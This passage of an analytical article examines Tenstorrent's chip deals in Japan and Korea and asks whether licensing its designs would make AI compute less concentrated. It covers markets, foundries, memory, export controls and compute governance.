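The division of labour resembles the one in the LSTC project. PFN will develop the AI chiplets, with memory stacked on top to shorten the distance data travels. Tenstorrent will develop processor chiplets that support confidential computing, which protects data even while a program is using it. Design & Reuse's *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project* lists five Japanese universities and research institutes that will work on scientific and robotic uses. It also lists Tenstorrent's Japanese subsidiary, which will help design the processor chiplets.

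NEDO is paying for research. Neither partner has invested in the other, and the companies have not said that PFN is taking a licence. They plan to commercialise the results after the five years, so a product is unlikely before late 2031. They haven't named a foundry. If they choose Rapidus, they will probably need the high-performance process that it has just postponed, but the delay may do little harm on a schedule this long.

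In both projects, Japan's public programmes chose Tenstorrent to supply general-purpose processors and gave the AI part to a Japanese organisation. That suits a government that wants domestic AI hardware, but it is less encouraging for Tensix, the design Tenstorrent hopes will challenge Nvidia.

### The servers at ai&

Tenstorrent's largest deployment in Japan consists of finished servers, not licensed designs. On June 30, 2026, Tenstorrent announced that ai&, a Japanese company that runs AI models for businesses, had installed more than 120 Galaxy servers. Each has 32 Blackhole chips, for a total of at least 3,840. ai& uses the servers to offer services such as chat and image analysis from within Japan. It also uses other companies' hardware, sending each task to whichever chip suits it best.

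In the release, Keller applies his argument to nations more directly than he has in interviews. He says Tenstorrent's single architecture, which is used in everything from licensable cores to large clusters, lets "a company, or a country, own its AI". But ai& has bought servers rather than a chip design, so it still relies on Tenstorrent for the next generation of chips and on Tenstorrent's foundry to make them.

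David Bennett, the chief executive and co-founder of ai&, called the installation "the largest sovereign AI compute footprint in Japan". He was Tenstorrent's chief customer officer when it signed the LSTC deal, and he announced its Japanese design centre the same day. Tenstorrent's showcase customer is therefore run by one of its former executives, so his praise of the servers isn't independent. The purchase may still have been a good one, since Bennett knows the hardware better than most buyers do.

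Bennett's claim about size doesn't hold up on an ordinary reading. ABCI 3.0, an AI supercomputer owned by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, opened in January 2025 with 6,128 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. It has more chips than ai&'s 120 Galaxy servers, and each H200 is considerably more powerful than a Blackhole chip. A public research institute owns and runs it in Japan, so it is hard to see why it wouldn't count as sovereign. Bennett could exclude it because it uses Nvidia's chips, but his own installation also uses American chips. Perhaps he meant only commercial services, in which case he should have said so. In the same release, Tenstorrent goes further and calls the installation the largest "in the region", without saying which region or how it measured size.

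Another Japanese customer, the self-driving company Turing, has bought a Blackhole chip and run it in a vehicle. Tenstorrent calls this a proof of concept, so it is not a production order.

### Korean money and Korean licences

Korean companies have invested a large amount of capital in Tenstorrent, unlike Japan. Several of these investors are also prospective users of its chips, so their investments are easy to mistake for chip orders. The table lists investments and orders separately.

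| Company | Invested in Tenstorrent? | Licensed a design? | Result known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor Group | Yes, from 2023 | No licence announced | Joint development, with no chip announced |
| LG Electronics | Yes | Yes, from 2023 | No product announced |
| Samsung | Yes, from 2023 | Yes, according to Tenstorrent | Quasar, a chiplet it was to manufacture, is late |
| Moreh | No investment known | No, it is a software partner | Joint work on AI servers |
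| BOS Semiconductors | No investment known | Very probably | A car chip with Tensix cores, with no volume sales confirmed |

In August 2023, Hyundai Motor invested $30 million in Tenstorrent and its sister company Kia invested $20 million. They planned to develop chips with Tenstorrent for cars and robots. Keller was courting large carmakers like Hyundai that month, and Hyundai also owns most of Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker. More than three years later, neither Hyundai nor Kia has announced a car or robot with a jointly developed chip. Carmakers need years to qualify a new chip for safety, so the lack of an announcement could mean slow progress or none.

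LG's deal with Tenstorrent was about designs from the beginning. In May 2023 the two companies agreed to build chiplets for LG's future televisions and cars, using Tenstorrent's RISC-V and AI technology. In return, Tenstorrent wanted LG's designs for compressing and decoding video, to use in its own data-centre products. They widened the partnership in November 2024 to cover chips for home appliances and smart homes. In October 2026, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips* (Rojas, 2026) still named LG and Samsung as licensees. LG is the best Korean example of a company that licensed Tenstorrent's designs to control its own chips, but it hasn't announced a television that contains such a chip.

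Samsung has invested in Tenstorrent through its Catalyst Fund, a venture fund, and pays to license its designs. As a foundry, Samsung also expects Tenstorrent to pay it for making chips. In October 2023 Tenstorrent chose Samsung's SF4X process for Quasar, a small, low-power AI chiplet that was meant to make it cheaper to build AI into other products. Quasar, which is Tenstorrent's own product rather than a licensee's, has been delayed. When Wheatley described Tenstorrent's range in October 2026, he listed servers, workstations and cards, with Blackhole chips in the smaller machines, but not Quasar. Customers who want to skip most of the design work by buying a ready-made AI chiplet from Tenstorrent need a product like Quasar.

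The largest Korean contribution came in December 2024, when Samsung Securities, a brokerage in the Samsung group, and AFW Partners, a Korean investment firm, led a $693 million funding round that valued Tenstorrent at about $2.6 billion. LG and Hyundai also took part. Rojas does not name Samsung, LG or Hyundai among the investors in the October 2026 round, which two other firms led, but his list is incomplete. Tenstorrent still described all three as backers in November.

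The Korean investors have done well on paper, although their deals haven't produced a chip. Tenstorrent's new valuation of $6.2 billion includes the $1.5 billion it had just raised, so investors valued the existing company at $4.7 billion. That is about 80 percent more than in December 2024, and the gain per share would be similar if Tenstorrent issued few other shares in between. That may be enough for a financial investor, but Hyundai and LG also hoped for technology, such as processors for cars, which a higher share price doesn't provide.

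Moreh, a Korean software company, writes software that divides AI work among many chips, and has adapted it for Tenstorrent's servers. Buyers of AI hardware often stay with Nvidia because their programs already run on it, so Moreh's software can help Tenstorrent sell servers by making them easier to adopt. Moreh has not licensed a chip design or become a chip maker through the partnership.

BOS Semiconductors, which designs chips for cars, has probably come closest to turning a Tenstorrent licence into a product. In January 2025 it presented Eagle-N, an AI accelerator chiplet for vehicles that contains Tenstorrent's Tensix cores. BOS would need Tenstorrent's permission to use the cores lawfully, so it almost certainly has some form of licence, although the terms are not public. Tenstorrent's standard description of itself lists licensees "including" Samsung and LG, so BOS could be one even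 though it is not named.

BOS gave a live demonstration at Tenstorrent's Tokyo event in June 2026. Tenstorrent didn't say in its announcement which chip BOS was showing, or whether any carmaker had ordered one. Hyundai has invested in BOS too, and might eventually get Tenstorrent's technology by buying a chip from the Korean supplier instead of designing its own.

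## Would licensing make AI compute less concentrated?

In March 2024, Keller told Korea JoongAng Daily in *Why Tenstorrent CEO Jim Keller isn't worried about Nvidia* that he expected the AI chip market to become diverse despite Nvidia's lead. As a precedent, he said that Intel had made most PC chips for years, "but there were 50 other successful companies that sold silicon ...".

Those fifty companies sold chips for products other than PCs and didn't take the PC market from Intel. Keller similarly said that Tenstorrent didn't need to invade Nvidia's territory, because even if most customers were too conservative to switch, 40 percent of a $100 billion market was still $40 billion. His forecast could therefore come true even if a few companies kept most of the world's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

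Keller also thought the market would get "very competitive in the next couple of years", and that prices would fall once growth slowed. Growth has not slowed, and the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get.

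### Chip design

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI attributes about half of those chips, and more than 66 percent of their computing power, to Nvidia. In its report on Tenstorrent's lobbying in Ottawa, The Logic puts Nvidia's share of the chip market at about 90 percent, but that figure may leave out chips that companies such as Google design for their own use.

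Google is the main reason Nvidia's share isn't higher. It holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own chips, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* Meta is also moving towards volume shipments of its own accelerator, and OpenAI is preparing a second custom chip with the American chip company Broadcom, according to Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia*.

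Chip designs are becoming more diverse, as Keller predicted, but largely because the biggest buyers now design their own. They need enough chips to break even on a custom design. Larger designers have bought some of the smaller ones. Soltys (2026), in *Did Canada lose its AI chip champions?*, notes that Untether AI and Taalas both sold to AMD. Ljubisa Bajic built Taalas after he left Tenstorrent.

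Licensing acts directly on this layer, since each licensee becomes a designer of AI chips, or at least of parts of them. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the market shares. It reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The shares in this table are invented:

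| Situation | Market shares (percent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80, 10, 5, 5 | 6,550 |
| Five licensees each take one point from the leader | 75, 10, 5, 5, and five at 1 | 5,780 |
| The second-largest company takes those five points | 75, 15, 5, 5 | 5,900 |
| One foundry makes every chip | 100 | 10,000 |

The five licensees lower the index by 770 points, almost entirely because the leader loses share. If the second-largest company took those five percentage points instead, the index would be only 120 points higher. On this measure, a Tenstorrent server that replaces an Nvidia server lowers concentration about as much as a licence does. Either way, the market stays far above the antitrust threshold. Nvidia's actual 66 percent share of computing power alone contributes 4,356 points.

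### Factories, packaging and memory

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing, which puts the index for this layer at 8,100 or more. If five licensees all send their designs to TSMC, the index doesn't fall. A licensee with source code can take its design to Samsung instead, or to Rapidus if Rapidus becomes a second source of 2nm chips, but it has to pay for a new layout.

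In 2025, however, memory and packaging were tighter constraints than factory space for advanced processors. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 percent of the world's output of advanced logic, the part of a chip that computes, but more than 90 percent each of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. HBM is very fast stacked memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. CoWoS joins HBM to the processor, and TSMC essentially controls that too. A licensee that designs a chip around HBM has to compete with those four buyers for it.

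Keller's approach is to avoid high-bandwidth memory (HBM). "You can't beat Nvidia if you use HBM," he told Bloomberg in 2024, because Nvidia buys the most and gets a better price. Tenstorrent's Blackhole cards use GDDR6, a cheaper memory common in graphics cards. Avoiding the inputs that were scarcest is the best reason to think that Tenstorrent's designs could add to the world's supply of compute instead of just dividing it differently. But this benefit comes more from the design than from the licence, and a buyer of a Galaxy server gets it too.

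Licensees also still depend on the memory makers. The companies that make HBM also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and in 2025 demand for AI chips pushed up memory prices for all of these products. HBM rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic stayed near 13 percent, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026). A processor licence covers the design of the logic. Controlling that design is valuable, because Nvidia earns its margin from it, but the licensee still has to buy most of what goes into the chip.

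### Ownership of data centres

Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, some of which compete with them in AI.

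AI compute is also concentrated geographically. Using Epoch AI's data, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States received 72 percent of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, and that its share was 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 percent.

A licence does little to reduce concentration, because someone still has to pay for the data centre and find the electricity. It could even help the largest owners of compute by giving them another source of chips. Keller told Ward-Foxton that he had pitched Tenstorrent's designs to all the major hyperscalers (the biggest cloud and internet companies), and that one of them was considering the AI core for a small chip.

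Licensing could spread compute more widely in products such as cars and televisions, where Hyundai and LG hope to use Tenstorrent's technology. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated accelerators from a handful of large designers, so its figures would miss most of this compute. Such products are the "other uses" in Keller's forecast, and the forecast is most likely to come true there. But companies don't train leading AI models on the chips in these products, so spreading compute this way would not weaken the position of the companies that own the big data centres.

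### Tenstorrent's size, and its turn towards servers

Tenstorrent is still very small compared with the market it wants to change. By December 2024 it had signed contracts worth nearly $150 million in total, while Nvidia was earning tens of billions of dollars from data centres every quarter. In June 2026 Tenstorrent was building 1,000 Galaxy servers and had sold at least half of them, Keller told Ward-Foxton. The 1,000 servers contain 32,000 chips in total. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is roughly 32,000 every four days.

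The $1.5 billion that Tenstorrent raised in October will pay for more Galaxy servers, new hardware and designs, and hiring, according to *Tenstorrent secures $1.5 billion USD* (Scott, 2026). The sum is large for a start-up but small compared with annual investment in AI, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $1 trillion. At that rate, the industry spends $1.5 billion in about thirteen hours.

The company also seems to be moving from licences to servers. In September 2025 its product chief said that most bookings had come from licensing, and a year later its best-selling product was the Galaxy server. The two statements aren't directly comparable, so they don't prove a shift, but the orders also suggest one. The largest order after a demonstration event in 2026 was for 96 Galaxy servers, or 3,072 chips, for a customer outside the United States. Only ai& in Japan had bought more. Keller has not given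 up on licensing, and said he was hoping for "a big deal" with Intel, Qualcomm or a hyperscaler. But if servers do become the main business, countries that approach Tenstorrent to own their AI will more often buy servers than license designs.

### What South Korea's national programme buys

South Korea is a good place to look for demand for alternative chips. It has large chip companies, and several of its biggest business groups have invested in Tenstorrent. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) calls the country the clear leader in sovereign AI.

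In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a contest to build an AI model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without a foreign laboratory. The government disqualified the internet company Naver because its model used image and audio components from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it allowed foreign chips. For the first round, it rented computing power equal to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and gave it to three of the teams. Motif, a start-up that came out of Tenstorrent's software partner Moreh, scored highest on benchmarks in the latest round and had the use of 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

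In July 2026 Korea announced a far larger next stage, a $919 billion plan for data centres that would draw 8.4 gigawatts by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. SK Group has committed to filling 2 gigawatts with Nvidia's Rubin systems, and Naver has signed up for another 200 megawatts. Kan and colleagues say Korea's own accelerator companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, remain behind Nvidia and AMD in scale, software and availability.

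Korea is therefore spreading the ownership of compute to another country while adding to Nvidia's sales. The first effect may be smaller than it looks, because Kan and colleagues expect Korean operators to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Samsung and LG have had licences from Tenstorrent throughout, with no visible effect on which chips the national programme uses. A government that wants a competitive model within two years can't wait for a licensee to design a chip.

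### Whether the dependence moves to the licensor

A country that does license from Tenstorrent no longer has to rely on Nvidia, but it relies on a new supplier, which can itself change. Tenstorrent was a Canadian company until November 2023, when it reincorporated in the United States, changing which country's law governs it. It moved because one of its backers wanted a larger stake but had internal rules that limited its holdings in foreign firms, according to *Tenstorrent says U.S. move was investor-driven part of US$693M fundraise* (Hemmadi, 2024). "We wanted to encourage them to invest more, so we did redomicile," said Bob Grim, the company's head of investor relations, who did not name the backer.

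A takeover would matter more, because Intel and Qualcomm, which have both reportedly made bids, sell processors that compete with what Tenstorrent's licensees might build. Either company would therefore have reasons to treat those licensees differently. Keller confirmed only that he had met both chief executives to offer them designs. The October funding round valued Tenstorrent below the $8 billion to $10 billion that Qualcomm was reportedly considering in June, which suggests that no firm offer of that size was available.

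Canada has had to decide how much a supplier's nationality matters. Tenstorrent hired a lobbyist in March 2026 to pursue federal money and contracts, and met officials five times in six months, The Logic reported. It already has equipment in data centres in Toronto and nearby Markham, and wants support for a large new one. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, objects that economic policy becomes meaningless if a company can qualify for funding through "some operations here or some historic association with Canada". In an interview with Soltys, AI minister Evan Solomon seemed content for companies that had left Canada to keep hiring there.

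The government's new rules are closer to the institute's view. Canada has a $1 billion fund that helps companies pay for compute, and since late November 2026 it has covered up to 80 percent of the bill if the cloud provider is sovereign. A provider qualifies as sovereign if Canadians own and run it and make its decisions in Canada, and if it keeps and processes the data there (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). The limit is 50 percent for a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary.

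As McIntyre describes them, these conditions apply to the company that runs the data centre, not the one that designed its chips. A Canadian-owned cloud using Nvidia servers would get the higher rate, while Tenstorrent's Canadian subsidiary would get the lower one. The fund therefore gives Canadian providers no reason to license a chip design.

US export controls are a harder problem. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and with several allies it also controls exports of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. US export law covers technology as well as goods, so a US company may need permission to send a restricted chip's design to some countries. Chips made abroad from American technology can fall under the same rules. It is uncertain how far these rules apply to Tenstorrent's designs, because the company develops much of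 its AI hardware in Toronto and in 2024 still held much of its IP in Canada. The rules currently pose little risk to licensees in Japan and Korea. A country on worse terms with Washington would have to consider that the rules have changed repeatedly since 2022.

A licensee with source code it is free to modify can still correct, change and manufacture the design after the vendor moves, fails or changes hands, whereas a customer that bought servers can only keep running the ones it has. But this depends on a contract that survives a change of owner, and Tenstorrent has not published its terms. The design will also age. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading AI chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and closer to two years for notable models in general. A licensee that lost its vendor would therefore have a few years at most to develop a successor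 for a data centre, though probably longer for a car.

A licensee would also need a foundry willing to serve it. The Chinese company Huawei designs its own Ascend AI chips and can change them without a licensor's permission, but it had to turn to a separate manufacturing chain after US controls restricted its access to TSMC. China now has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips.

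### Concentration and the regulation of AI

Some researchers see an advantage in concentration. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argued that compute gives governments an unusually practical way to regulate AI. Officials can detect large data centres, count chips and restrict who gets them, which is hard to do with data or algorithms, and there are only a few suppliers to regulate.

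Governments already use compute in this way. Several impose extra requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of it, and the export controls depend on there being few suppliers. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. American policymakers are now interested in ways to verify where a chip is. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses these methods with one of the researchers who assessed them for CSET.

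Licensing would complicate such checks. A regulator that wants a location feature in every AI chip can negotiate with a handful of designers today. With many licensees, it would have to negotiate with each one, and a licensee that can rewrite the source code could remove the feature. But nearly all licensees would still need TSMC to make their chips, so a government could impose its conditions there. A second advanced foundry outside American influence would affect this kind of regulation far more than a dozen new Ascalon licensees would.

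Other writers worry more about who holds the power that concentration creates. Kan and colleagues say that access to the most advanced models is "at the mercy of Anthropic, OpenAI, and the United States government". They point out that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and they expect access to become more restricted. They think a country can fully protect itself only by training its own model on its own chips. Analysts quoted in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) think the few companies that own most of the compute could dictate how fast AI develops. Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls on compute could centralise power.

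Keller's comments on diversity are about markets rather than regulation. When Tenstorrent announced its funding in October 2026, he said the future of compute was "owned by the people building on it", which could be true under strict regulation or none. Licensing alone would probably let more companies and countries own chip designs, but leave the United States and its allies able to decide who can have the chips made.
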